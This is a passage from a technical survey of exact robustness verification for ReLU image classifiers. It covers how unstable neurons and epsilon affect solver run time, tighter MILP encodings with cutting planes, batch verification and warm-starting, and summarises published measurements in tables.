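Training changes every weight in a network, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of unstable ReLUs. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) provides a cleaner test by varying the number of 0-or-1 variables while keeping the network and the image the same. It uses a MILP that treats a chosen number of ReLUs exactly and relaxes the rest. On one MNIST image and a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, run time grew exponentially with the number of ReLUs treated exactly.

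Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, describe ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it has more unstable ReLUs but computes exactly the same function.

Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 3 and 7. The ReLU is always on, so it costs the solver nothing. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the ReLU with two new ones:

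a = ReLU(z − 4.5) and b = ReLU(4.5 − z).

A third ReLU in an extra layer then computes ReLU(a − b + 4.5). If z is 6, a is 1.5 and b is 0, so the result is 6. If z is 4, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so the result is 4. The output always equals z, as before, but a and b both switch on and off within the box.

Only two of the four possible on/off patterns for the two new ReLUs matter, because one ReLU is on exactly when the other is off. A verifier that treats them separately doesn't use this relationship, and its relaxation also becomes looser. At z = 4.5, the triangle relaxation lets a and b each take any value from 0 to about 0.94. The third ReLU's input can then range from about 3.56 to 5.44, although its true value is 4.5.

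The rewritten network is also larger, which could slow a verifier down by itself. Li and Nguyen controlled for this by making a second version with the same extra neurons and layer, but with settings that create no new instability. They ran four verifiers on 41 MNIST problems that all four could solve in their original form, and took the median of five runs for each problem.

| Verifier (measurements of 2025) | Same size, no added instability (mean) | Added instability (mean) | Added instability (median) |
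|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |

Each number is the run time as a multiple of the time for the original network. Extra size alone made little difference, and Marabou became faster. Added instability made every verifier take at least six times as long on average. Runs that hit the time limit are counted as ending there, so the true slowdown is larger.

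The medians are much lower than the means. Li and Nguyen chose easy problems to start from, and for the easiest ones most of the time goes into loading the network and starting the software. The harder the original problem was, the more the added instability tended to slow it down. On two sets of convolutional and residual networks, 55 of the rewritten problems had timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, and only seven were solved.

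On the residual networks, however, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on average when only the size increased, and it timed out on some problems that it solved quickly in both their original and destabilised forms. Li and Nguyen list this as an oddity that deserves further investigation.

The same mechanism should apply to MIPVerify, although it is not one of the four verifiers. Ladner and colleagues record that the 2026 verification competition included a set of ReluSplitter problems in its benchmarks.

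### What the count of unstable ReLUs misses

The same network takes longer to verify when more of its ReLUs are unstable, but the number of unstable ReLUs predicts the slowdown poorly. The worst-case estimate, which *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also uses, doubles the size of the search for each unstable ReLU. Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 278 to 101, which by this estimate should have shrunk the search by a factor of 2^177, or about 10^53, but the solve time fell by a factor of only 13.

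A network with fewer unstable ReLUs can even take longer to verify. With the stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 54 unstable ReLUs and took the solver 22.33 seconds per image, while their MNIST network at epsilon 0.1 had 101 and took 0.49 seconds. They also saw some images take a long time despite having few 0-or-1 variables, and left the reason as an open question.

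Troxell and colleagues looked for other causes by measuring several properties of each problem and comparing them with the timeouts of five verifiers. One property is how loose the interval arithmetic bound is. To measure this, they sample pictures from the box, take the smallest margin they find, and divide the gap between that margin and the interval bound by the margin. In a standard set of 90 problems on fully connected MNIST networks, this ratio is at least 200,000 for the last 16 problems, far higher than for the rest. They suggest that loose bounds are the main obstacle there.

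Another property is how many pixels the margin depends on. If g is the list of the margin's slopes with respect to each pixel, they compute

(Σ |gᵢ|)² / Σ gᵢ²

and average it over the sampled pictures. The result is 1 if only one pixel matters and r if r pixels matter equally. When this number is small, the share of unstable ReLUs has little effect on how often the verifiers time out. A verifier that splits the box into smaller boxes can then settle the problem by dividing the ranges of a few pixels. In a set of 30 problems on convolutional networks, seven consecutive ones had values above 1,000, and no more than two of the five verifiers could prove any one of them.

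Loose bounds alone can also slow verification. Troxell and colleagues built networks in which the correct label's score is constant and each rival's score is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, minus a constant. Such a sum is convex, so its maximum over the box is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove robustness. The slope of these networks barely varies across the sampled pictures, yet the verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser. α,β-CROWN proved 19 of the 22 instances and Marabou proved 12.

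## How does run time change with epsilon?

A larger epsilon widens the bounds on the neurons, which makes more ReLUs unstable and loosens the relaxation. It also changes the distance between epsilon and the image's critical radius, which determines how narrowly the image passes or fails the robustness check. In the two-pixel network, interval arithmetic is enough to prove robustness when epsilon is below 0.0625, but the proof needs branching when epsilon is between 0.0833 and the critical radius of 0.125.

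Below the critical radius, both effects make the query harder as epsilon grows. Above it, the bounds keep getting looser, which makes the query harder, but adversarial examples also fill more of the box and become easier to find. We therefore expect the run time for a single image to rise up to the critical radius and fall beyond it, though the evidence for the rise is stronger.

### More unstable ReLUs

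For a ReLU in the first layer, we can calculate the epsilon at which it becomes unstable. Let z₀ be its input for the original picture and S the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Changing every pixel by up to epsilon moves the input by at most epsilon × S in either direction (or less, if some pixels are close to black or white). The ReLU is therefore stable until epsilon reaches |z₀|/S. With z₀ = 0.6 and S = 5, it becomes unstable at an epsilon of 0.12.

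The ReLU then stays unstable for every larger epsilon, because each box contains all the smaller ones. Its triangle relaxation also grows. When the input is 0, the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.32 at epsilon 0.2 and up to 0.91 at epsilon 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues varied epsilon for three of their MNIST networks and counted the unstable ReLUs. On the small convolutional network that Kolter and Wong had trained for epsilon 0.1, the count rose sharply once epsilon passed 0.102. On the other two, a 500-ReLU network trained with a semidefinite certificate and a 400-ReLU network trained on PGD examples, the count rose without a sharp jump.

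The jump probably comes from the training method. Kolter and Wong's method minimises a bound computed over the whole 0.1 box, which favours weights that keep ReLU inputs away from zero inside that box but not outside it. Many ReLUs can then become unstable at almost the same epsilon. PGD training doesn't compute such bounds, and the 400-ReLU network was in any case trained on perturbations of up to 0.15. The experiment counted ReLUs but didn't measure run time, so we don't know how much slower verification becomes past 0.102.

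Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty has a similar weakness, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. The penalty depends on neuron bounds for one epsilon, and those bounds shift when epsilon changes. During training, Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead search the box for a picture that switches the neurons differently from the original, then penalise the difference, which requires no bounds. They report that the resulting networks stay easy to verify at several radii, while networks trained by the other methods they tested become harder to verify as the radius grows.

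### Times at epsilon 0.1 to 0.4

Tjeng and colleagues verified four networks with the small convolutional design and Kolter and Wong's training, each at a different epsilon.

| Epsilon (measurements of 2017–2019) | Mean time | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Mean nodes | 95th percentile of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.52 s | 121 | 6.57 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.32 s | 116 | 5.84 | 15.7 | 1 |
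| 0.3 | 5.13 s | 151 | 4.57 | 31.6 | 119 |
| 0.4 | 5.07 s | 173 | 2.67 | 57.3 | 320 |

Epsilon quadruples from the first row to the last, but the mean time rises by only 44% and is highest at 0.2. Each row is a different network, trained for the epsilon in that row, so this doesn't mean that epsilon has little effect on run time for a fixed network. Training for a larger epsilon offsets some of the extra time needed to verify at that epsilon. For example, the number of unstable ReLUs falls slightly between 0.1 and 0.2, which can't happen on a fixed network.

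The search gets longer in every row, with 30 times as many nodes at epsilon 0.4 as at 0.1. This adds little to the total time because each node takes little time and, at least at 0.1, almost all the time goes into computing bounds. Misclassified images, which need no search, may also lower the mean times in the later rows. Leaving them out could raise the mean to 6.9 seconds at 0.4, where the network misclassifies 26% of the test images before any perturbation, but only to 3.6 seconds at 0.1.

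On the larger convolutional design, run time rose with epsilon. The mean was 46 seconds for the network trained and tested at an epsilon of 0.1 and 99 seconds for the one trained and tested at 0.3. The number of unstable ReLUs also rose, from 312 to 576.

Separating the two influences requires testing each network at several values of epsilon. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) did this for networks whose weights and activations take only two values. The same network took longer to verify as epsilon grew, but at a fixed epsilon, networks trained for larger perturbations were faster to verify. The sizes of these effects may differ for ReLU networks, but similar opposing effects would explain why the times in the table show no clear trend.

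### Why close calls are expensive

Just below the critical radius, the classifier is robust but its smallest margin is close to zero. The solver can discard a node only when the error in the node's relaxation is smaller than the margin there, so it has to keep splitting until its bounds are almost exact.

Adversarial examples are rare just above the critical radius. In the two-pixel network, they fill about 2% of the box at epsilon 0.13 and 22% at epsilon 0.2.

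Attacks often miss these rare examples. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact critical radii for the four networks in the table, grouped the vulnerable images by critical radius, and ran PGD once on each image from a random starting point. PGD was very successful when the critical radius was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the critical radius approached epsilon. They explain that PGD works only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to an adversarial example, and there are fewer such points when the nearest adversarial example is far away.

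The main results imply that PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable images as epsilon grew: 11% at epsilon 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. These figures exclude images that the classifier gets wrong even without a perturbation.

A complete verifier is slow on images where the attack misses an adversarial example within epsilon. No bound can prove robustness because the classifier isn't robust on these images, so only the search can settle the query. Tjeng and colleagues also warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside epsilon, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

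Troxell and colleagues build difficult test problems for verifiers by computing an image's exact critical radius with a MILP and setting epsilon slightly below it. The correct answer is then "robust", but only by a small margin.

### Does run time rise and then fall?

*FocusBranch* (2026) provides some evidence that run time rises with epsilon, although its epsilon is the number of pixels that may change, not the size of the change. Its verifier settled 99.8% of instances when three pixels could change, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five, with a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks. Part of this drop comes from the growing number of possible pixel sets, which has no counterpart for the l-infinity box. A 784-pixel image has 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five.

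The fall in run time beyond the critical radius depends on the software. In their 2026 study of warmstarting, Bosman and colleagues tested three fixed MNIST networks on up to ten images each. They tried 20 values of epsilon between 0.001 and 0.4, then approached the point where the result changes from robust to non-robust from both sides in steps of 0.002, stopping when the solver reached its one-hour limit.

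| Network (measurements of 2026) | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Timed out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 |
| net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 |
| net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 |

Many of the timeouts were near the changeover, as expected, but most of the queries that should have produced an adversarial example also timed out. On net_256x4 the solver found no adversarial examples, even though 16 of the 20 initial values of epsilon were above the network's average critical radius, which an earlier study (Bosman et al., 2025) put at about 0.07.

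The 2026 study used SYMPHONY, an open-source general-purpose solver that doesn't run an attack first. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this is why it missed adversarial examples that a specialised verifier would have found quickly. Not all MILP solvers have this problem. With MIPVerify's tighter bounds, Gurobi settled every image at epsilon 0.4 on a network that fails on almost half of them.

### How wide is the hard zone?

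The 2025 study also gives an idea of how far verification remains difficult on either side of the critical radius. For each image, Bosman and colleagues searched for the largest epsilon at which a verifier could prove robustness and the smallest at which it found an adversarial example. Between these two values, the verifier gave no answer, usually because it ran out of memory or reached the one-hour limit for each query.

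| Network and training (measurements of 2025) | Mean largest epsilon proved | Mean gap | Images with a failed query in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, standard | 0.031 | 0.002 | 5% |
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35% |
| MNIST, convolutional, standard | 0.127 | 0.016 | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional, PGD at 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 99% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected, standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% |
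| Traffic signs, fully connected, PGD | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% |

The gap can't be smaller than the spacing between the tested values of epsilon, which was 0.002 for MNIST and about 0.004 for traffic signs. The hard zone is very thin on the fully connected MNIST network. On the convolutional network trained with PGD, it runs from 0.133 to 0.186 on average. On the traffic-sign network, it is wider than the range of epsilon that the verifier could prove safe, so there is almost no easy region below the critical radius.

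These gaps reflect more than search time. Many queries on the convolutional networks failed with errors instead of timeouts, though all the failures on the traffic-sign network were timeouts. The two fully connected MNIST rows also come from a CPU-based verifier, while the others come from α,β-CROWN running on GPUs.

On the fully connected MNIST network in the table, PGD training raised the number of timeouts from 3 to 178 and the average time per image from 1.1 to 4.7 CPU hours. Both effects of epsilon probably contribute to the increase. The critical radii are almost nine times as large after PGD training, so the bounds are much looser at values of epsilon close to them.

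A larger critical radius doesn't always mean a slower search. Bosman and colleagues also tested a smaller convolutional MNIST design with three kinds of training. The search took 0.8 GPU hours per image for the version trained with DiffAI, a method that includes bounds over the whole box in the training objective. It took 2.7 hours for the version with standard training and 10.1 hours for the PGD version, although the mean epsilon proved was similar for all three, between 0.138 and 0.159.

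### How critical radii vary between images

Each image has its own critical radius, so a given epsilon is hard to verify for some images and easy for others. The run time for a test set therefore depends on how many of its images have a critical radius near the chosen epsilon.

Bosman and colleagues estimated these radii for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with standard training, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. The average radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test didn't reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Under such a distribution, most images have fairly small radii and a few have much larger ones.

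The log-normal shape may be only an approximation. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 more images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported it. They attribute this to how the test behaves with large samples and with radii rounded to a grid, but a larger sample also makes real departures from the log-normal shape easier to detect. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks didn't fit the shape even with the smaller sample.

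The distribution of radii did not differ significantly between training and test images. A developer could therefore estimate the distribution from a modest sample and use it to predict how many images will have radii close to a given epsilon.

Each network needs its own prediction. On test images, the rank correlation between the critical radii for two networks averaged only 0.39, so an image whose critical radius is near epsilon for one network may be easy for another. Which network is more robust can also change with epsilon. At epsilon 0.012, one network was robust on all the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93% of those it classified correctly. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

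### What does it cost to find a critical radius?

For the same 12 networks, finding one critical radius by binary search took an average of 10,162 seconds of CPU time, or 2.8 hours. With two queries running at a time, the average ranged from about 26 minutes of CPU time per image on the fastest network to about five hours on the slowest. At five hours per image, the full MNIST test set would take almost six years on one processor core.

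Binary search is slow because its queries soon fall close to the critical radius, where they are hardest to answer. If every query gets an answer, the first four narrow the search range from a width of 0.4 to about 0.025, so every later query is within about 0.013 of the critical radius. Someone who needs only a rough value can stop after those four and avoid the hardest queries.

Running several queries in parallel gives an answer sooner, and the search can cancel queries that earlier results make redundant. Running eight queries at a time cut the average wait from 2.7 hours to 1.2 hours, but CPU time rose 2.7-fold. Sixteen at a time was slower than eight, which Bosman and colleagues attributed to each query having less memory. These searches started every query from scratch, although reusing work from one epsilon to the next can save time.

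Bosman and colleagues released their software as a Python package called VERONA. According to its *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework* page, one script can run an experiment over many networks, images and epsilon values, using either attacks or formal verifiers.

MIPVerify minimises the distance to an adversarial example directly, in one solve instead of a dozen. However, it must start from a box that contains the closest adversarial example, so its neuron bounds are looser than for a query at a small epsilon. On MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found the exact distance to a chosen wrong label 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. Bosman and colleagues chose repeated queries because that approach works with any verifier. They also mention MarabouOpt, a version of the Marabou verifier that minimises the distance directly and solves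 more problems than MIPVerify on some benchmarks.

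## Can the integer program be made easier to solve?

A MILP solver has to branch because its LP relaxation allows outputs that the network can't produce. Adding constraints that exclude more of these outputs from the start can reduce the branching. Verifying a test set or searching for a critical radius also involves many similar queries, which can share work.

### Where the standard encoding is loose

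MIPVerify's four constraints are the tightest possible for a ReLU on its own. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) call such an encoding *ideal*, meaning that the variable a is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation. A linear program like this one always has an optimal solution at a corner, so a program with only this ReLU and its input z would never need branching.

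In a network, though, z is a weighted sum of earlier values that each have their own range, and the four constraints use only the sum. Anderson and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs range from 0 to 1. The sum is −0.5 at both (½, ½) and (1, 0), so the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.25 at either point. No convex relaxation can lower this limit at (½, ½), because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. At (1, 0), however, adding the constraint y ≤ ½x₂, which the real neuron always satisfies, would lower the limit to 0.

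The error can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. If half are 1 and half are −1, the tightest relaxation allows only an output of 0, but the standard one allows outputs up to 50.

### A constraint for every subset of inputs

Write the ReLU's input as z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Let sᵢ be the end of xᵢ's range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and tᵢ the end that makes it largest. Anderson and colleagues use one constraint for every set I of inputs:

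y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ(1 − a)) + a(b + Σ wᵢtᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest.

These constraints never exclude an input-output pair that the real neuron can produce. If a = 0, the output is 0 and the right-hand side is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ) over I, which can't be negative. If a = 1, the output is b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the right-hand side is the same expression with xᵢ replaced by tᵢ for inputs outside I, which can't make it smaller.

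Putting every input in I gives y ≤ z − l(1 − a), and leaving I empty gives y ≤ u·a, where l and u come from interval arithmetic. The standard encoding already contains these two members of the family. The whole family, together with y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, is an ideal formulation of a ReLU combined with its weighted sum. But no member is redundant, so a ReLU with 784 inputs would need 2^784 constraints, or about 10^236.

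The solver can avoid this by adding constraints only when a solution violates them, a technique called *cutting planes* that some GPU-based verifiers also use. After solving a linear program, it compares wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ(1 − a)) with a·wᵢtᵢ for each input and puts the input in I if the first is smaller. The resulting I gives the lowest right-hand side in the family. If y exceeds it, the solver adds that constraint and solves the program again. Otherwise, y satisfies all 10^236 constraints. The check takes one pass over the inputs.

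Two such cuts are enough for the two-pixel network at epsilon 0.1. Its relaxation had an optimal solution at (0.6, 0.5), where both ReLUs output 0.15 with a = ¾. For the first ReLU, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the comparison puts only x₂ in I. The constraint is then y₁ ≤ 0.6 − x₂, which allows at most 0.1 at this picture. For the second ReLU, the same steps give y₂ ≤ x₂ − 0.4. Adding the two gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.2,

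which is the rival's true maximum. The margin is therefore at least 0.05, and the solver needs two linear programs and no branching, where the standard encoding needed five nodes.

Combining ideal encodings of individual neurons doesn't generally produce an ideal encoding of a larger network.

Another ideal encoding needs no cuts, but it gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs and two layers of 256 ReLUs, these copies raise the number of continuous variables from about 1,300 to about 267,500.

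Anderson and colleagues also tighten the encoding of the maximum function, which max-pooling layers use. Suppose a layer takes the larger of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. MIPVerify bounds the two values separately, so when the second is larger, its constraint allows the maximum to exceed the first by up to 1.2. Bounding their difference directly reduces this limit to 0.2.

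### Solve times with the stronger constraints

Anderson and colleagues tested the encodings on an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs at epsilon 0.1. They trained one version normally and another with L1 regularisation, then created 100 problems for each by pairing random test images with random wrong labels. They gave Gurobi 7.5.2 one thread and 30 minutes per problem.

| Encoding (measurements of 2018–2019) | Standard training | L1 regularisation |
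|---|---|---|
| Standard, plus cuts from the new family | 174 s | 9 s |
| Standard, with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Standard, without cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |

The times are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to extreme values than ordinary averages do.

The new cuts made solving 7 times as fast on the first network and 47 times as fast on the second. With the standard encoding and Gurobi's own cuts, 79 of the 100 problems on the first network timed out. On the second, the solver finished every problem in under two minutes with the new cuts, but left 30 unsolved with the standard encoding.

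The regularised network gained more even though it was already easier to verify, with 73% of its ReLUs stable compared with 28% for the other network. Both networks are small, and the solver had to find the exact maximum of the wrong label's score minus the correct label's. A verifier that stops once it has determined the sign of that maximum might gain less. The experiment also used Google's tf.opt software, so it compares encodings but does not measure an improvement to MIPVerify.

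### The limit on relaxing ReLUs one at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much a verifier could prove without branching if it kept the triangle relaxation but computed everything else as well as possible. They solved linear programs for the bounds on every neuron and again for the final margins, which gives the best result possible for any method that relaxes each ReLU separately from its weighted sum. The study took more than 22 CPU-years.

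They compared it with PGD and with MIPVerify, which had an hour per image. These are their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs:

| Training and epsilon (measurements of 2019) | Adversarial error found by PGD | Range from MIPVerify | Upper bound from the best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% |
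| PGD, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| Kolter and Wong, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| Kolter and Wong, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% |

In the third row, the relaxation's upper bound is more than 45 percentage points above the error PGD found. An approximation that needs much less computation gave an upper bound of 71.34%, so solving the linear programs exactly removed only a small part of the gap. On Kolter and Wong's networks, the relaxation comes within three percentage points of the exact answer, which is consistent with MIPVerify needing little branching there.

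Salman and colleagues call this limit a *convex relaxation barrier*, and note that the encoding of Anderson and colleagues isn't subject to it because it relaxes each ReLU together with its weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) used this encoding to build two incomplete verifiers in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They removed the variable a from the constraints, leaving an equally tight family in x and y alone. An unstable ReLU with ten inputs then needs between 10 and 1,260 upper constraints.

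Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe two verifiers. One solves linear programs repeatedly, adding violated constraints each time. The other passes linear bounds back through the network, which is much faster. They report that even the faster one verified more images than the best possible method based on the triangle relaxation.

The stronger relaxation still can't replace the search. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that the relaxation can be solved in polynomial time despite its exponentially many constraints, so if it always gave the exact margin, it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

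### Activations with more than two pieces

*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extended the cuts to *staircase functions*, which are made of straight pieces that are either flat or share one slope, and which may jump between pieces. A ReLU is a staircase with two pieces. Quantised networks, which store each neuron's output in a few bits, use staircases with many flat steps.

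Finding a violated constraint takes roughly n log n steps for n inputs, plus time proportional to the number of pieces if there are more pieces than inputs. The method also covers every other piecewise linear activation, because each one is a sum of staircases. For example, a seven-piece approximation of the tanh function is a sum of two staircases.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette tested quantised MNIST networks with two layers of 256 neurons. Used as an incomplete verifier, the stronger relaxation proved a few more images robust than the standard relaxation did, but took slightly longer. With 32-piece activations at epsilon 0.032, it verified 44 of 150 images in 1.41 seconds each, against 33 in 1.14 seconds each for the standard relaxation.

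It is doubtful that the stronger encoding helps exact verification. With a limit of two or three minutes per image, both encodings timed out in five of the six settings, although the stronger one left slightly smaller gaps between its bounds. In the remaining setting, it reduced the mean number of nodes from 3,926 to 2,984, but finding the cuts took more time than the smaller search tree saved. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette conclude that their encoding is faster in most instances, but their exact runs don't support this.

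### Verifying pictures in batches

BaVerLy, the batch verifier that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built on MIPVerify, uses one search for several images by merging them at a later layer. Merging them at the input would make the box far too large, since even the two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 at some pixel. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen merged 100 images of the digit 0 at the input, they proved at most two robust in ten hours. BaVerLy settled all 100 in 1.36 hours.

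It works on pictures with the same label, as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Group pictures that differ in the fewest ReLUs. If a ReLU is on for one picture and off for another, it has to be unstable in the merged problem, so each difference can make the search harder.
3. Take a small batch and bound the neurons separately for each picture, up to a chosen layer.
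4. Build a single MILP for the remaining layers. Each picture has a 0-or-1 variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. It selects the ranges that the chosen layer's outputs can take for that picture.

If the MILP has no solution, every picture in the batch is robust. Otherwise, the variable that equals 1 in the solution identifies a picture that may not be robust. The solution can be a false alarm, because the ranges include combinations of values that the early layers never produce. BaVerLy therefore runs MIPVerify on the full network for that picture, reusing the bounds it has already computed. It then sets the picture's variable to 0 and resumes the search for the rest of the batch.

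For convolutional networks, BaVerLy merges pictures after the last convolutional layer. For fully connected networks, it times one picture at each possible layer and picks the fastest layer. It also learns the best batch size as it runs by tracking how many pictures per second it verifies at each size. In tests at a tiny epsilon, learning the batch size was 1.5 to 4.5 times as fast as choosing sizes at random.

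Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with one-by-one verification on the first 100 test images of each dataset.

| Network and epsilon (measurements of 2025) | ReLUs | Proved robust | One by one | BaVerLy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers, 0.03 | 500 | 84 of 92 | 11.71 h | 4.85 h | 2.4 |
| MNIST, six layers, 0.03 | 600 | 80 of 92 | 18.85 h | 11.80 h | 1.6 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 3,604 | 69 of 88 | 27.86 h | 19.33 h | 1.4 |
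| MNIST, medium convolutional, 0.03 | 5,704 | 98 of 100 | 31.98 h | 11.96 h | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional, 0.001 | 7,144 | 49 of 50 | 4.03 h | 2.43 h | 1.6 |

Batches help most when nearly all the images are robust, since a non-robust image always needs a separate run. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tested 20 sets of 100 images with the same label. In the five sets where fewer than 90% of the correctly classified images were robust, the speedup was at most 1.7. In the other 15, it averaged 2.5 and reached 4.1.

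The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. An epsilon of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the box contains no other 8-bit image.

### Reusing a finished search

*Warm starting* a solver means starting a new search with information from an earlier one. In a 2026 study, Bosman and colleagues reused SYMPHONY's search tree and cuts after changing epsilon, the image or the network.

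A change in epsilon keeps the most information from the old search. It only moves the limits on each pixel, so it can be treated as a change to the constants in the constraints. The solution at each node of the old tree includes a formula for how the node's bound depends on those constants, so the solver can update the old bounds and start with a valid bound for the new query. If the new epsilon is smaller, everything from the old search is still valid, because the new box lies inside the old one. If it is larger, some cuts and bounds may no longer hold, and the solver may have to reopen nodes it had discarded.

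A new image or network also changes the variables' coefficients. The solver can keep the shape of the search tree, but it has to recompute the relaxations, and the old bounds and cuts may be invalid.

The table combines the results for the three fully connected MNIST networks. Each pair consists of a solved query and a second query that starts from it, and the times are for the second query only.

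| What changed (measurements of 2026) | Pairs | Mean time from scratch | Mean time with warm start | Faster | Slower | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, robust both times | 1,780 | 605 s | 41 s | 1,444 | 23 | 0 |
| Epsilon, robust then timed out | 170 | 3,600 s | 436 s | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Epsilon, not robust both times | 120 | 142 s | 731 s | 4 | 116 | 0 |
| Epsilon, not robust then timed out | 21 | 3,600 s | 512 s | 21 | 0 | 21 |
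| Image | 231 | 1,560 s | 230 s | 150 | 30 | 52 |
| Network | 133 | 978 s | 350 s | 54 | 43 | 12 |

Warm starting helped most with proofs of robustness at several values of epsilon, where it made the second query about 15 times as fast. It made finding adversarial examples take about five times as long, although those queries were already fairly quick. When the network changed between queries, the gain came mostly from queries that had timed out before. For the rest, a warm start was about as likely to slow the solver down as to speed it up. Another 69 pairs ended in errors.

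The perfect success rate on timed-out queries with a new epsilon is probably misleading. Bosman and colleagues set out to pair every such query with the nearest solved one. The original runs had 474 timeouts, but the results include only 191 of these pairs, all solved, so they may leave out the failures. The paper's conclusion also disagrees with its results table. The conclusion reports that warm starting solved 300 of the 474 timeouts and slowed down 301 of 1,128 cases, while the table adds up to 255 newly solved pairs and 212 slower ones out of 2,455.

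The comparison also starts from a weak solver, SYMPHONY, which Bosman and colleagues warn against treating as a state-of-the-art baseline. They chose it because it was the only open-source MILP solver they knew of with built-in warm starting. Gurobi also supports warm starts, but its makers don't document what it reuses. A solver with tighter bounds would build smaller search trees, so warm starting would have less work to save.

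### How the gains compare

| Method | Largest network tested | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts from the subset constraints | 692 ReLUs | 7 and 47 times | standard encoding in Gurobi |
| Batches | 7,144 ReLUs | 1.4 to 4.1 times | MIPVerify with Gurobi |
| Warm start, new epsilon, robust both times | 1,024 ReLUs | 15 times | SYMPHONY from scratch |
| Warm start, new image | 1,024 ReLUs | 7 times | SYMPHONY from scratch |

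Of these methods, BaVerLy has the smallest speedups but the strongest evidence for them. Only its developers compared their method directly with MIPVerify, and they used larger networks.

The speedups for cuts and warm starts also apply only to solving the MILP. Even an instant solve would barely help when MIPVerify spends almost all its time building the MILP, as it did on Kolter and Wong's network with 4,804 ReLUs. Solving took most of the time on Xiao and colleagues' network with PGD training only, so solving seven times as fast would make the whole run 3.4 times as fast. BaVerLy also saves some building time because it bounds the neurons in the later layers once per batch.

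None of these experiments used a network close in size to the 107,496-ReLU CIFAR-10 network that MIPVerify handled, whose training had already made it easy to verify. BaVerLy still uses the standard constraints for each ReLU, so combining it with the stronger cuts could tighten its batch MILPs.

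## What do today's complete verifiers do, and how far do they reach?

The leading complete verifiers of 2026 use branch and bound, as MIPVerify's solver does, but they usually bound each node without solving a linear program. The most successful, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), was developed by a team led from the University of Illinois and won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, in 2021, 2025 and 2026. The α and β in its name stand for the slopes and multipliers that it tunes while it runs.

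### Bounds without linear programs

Bound propagation puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the bounds on the output depend only on the input pixels.

In the two-pixel network at epsilon 0.1, this gives the same lower bound on the margin as the LP relaxation, −0.05, but uses only additions and multiplications.

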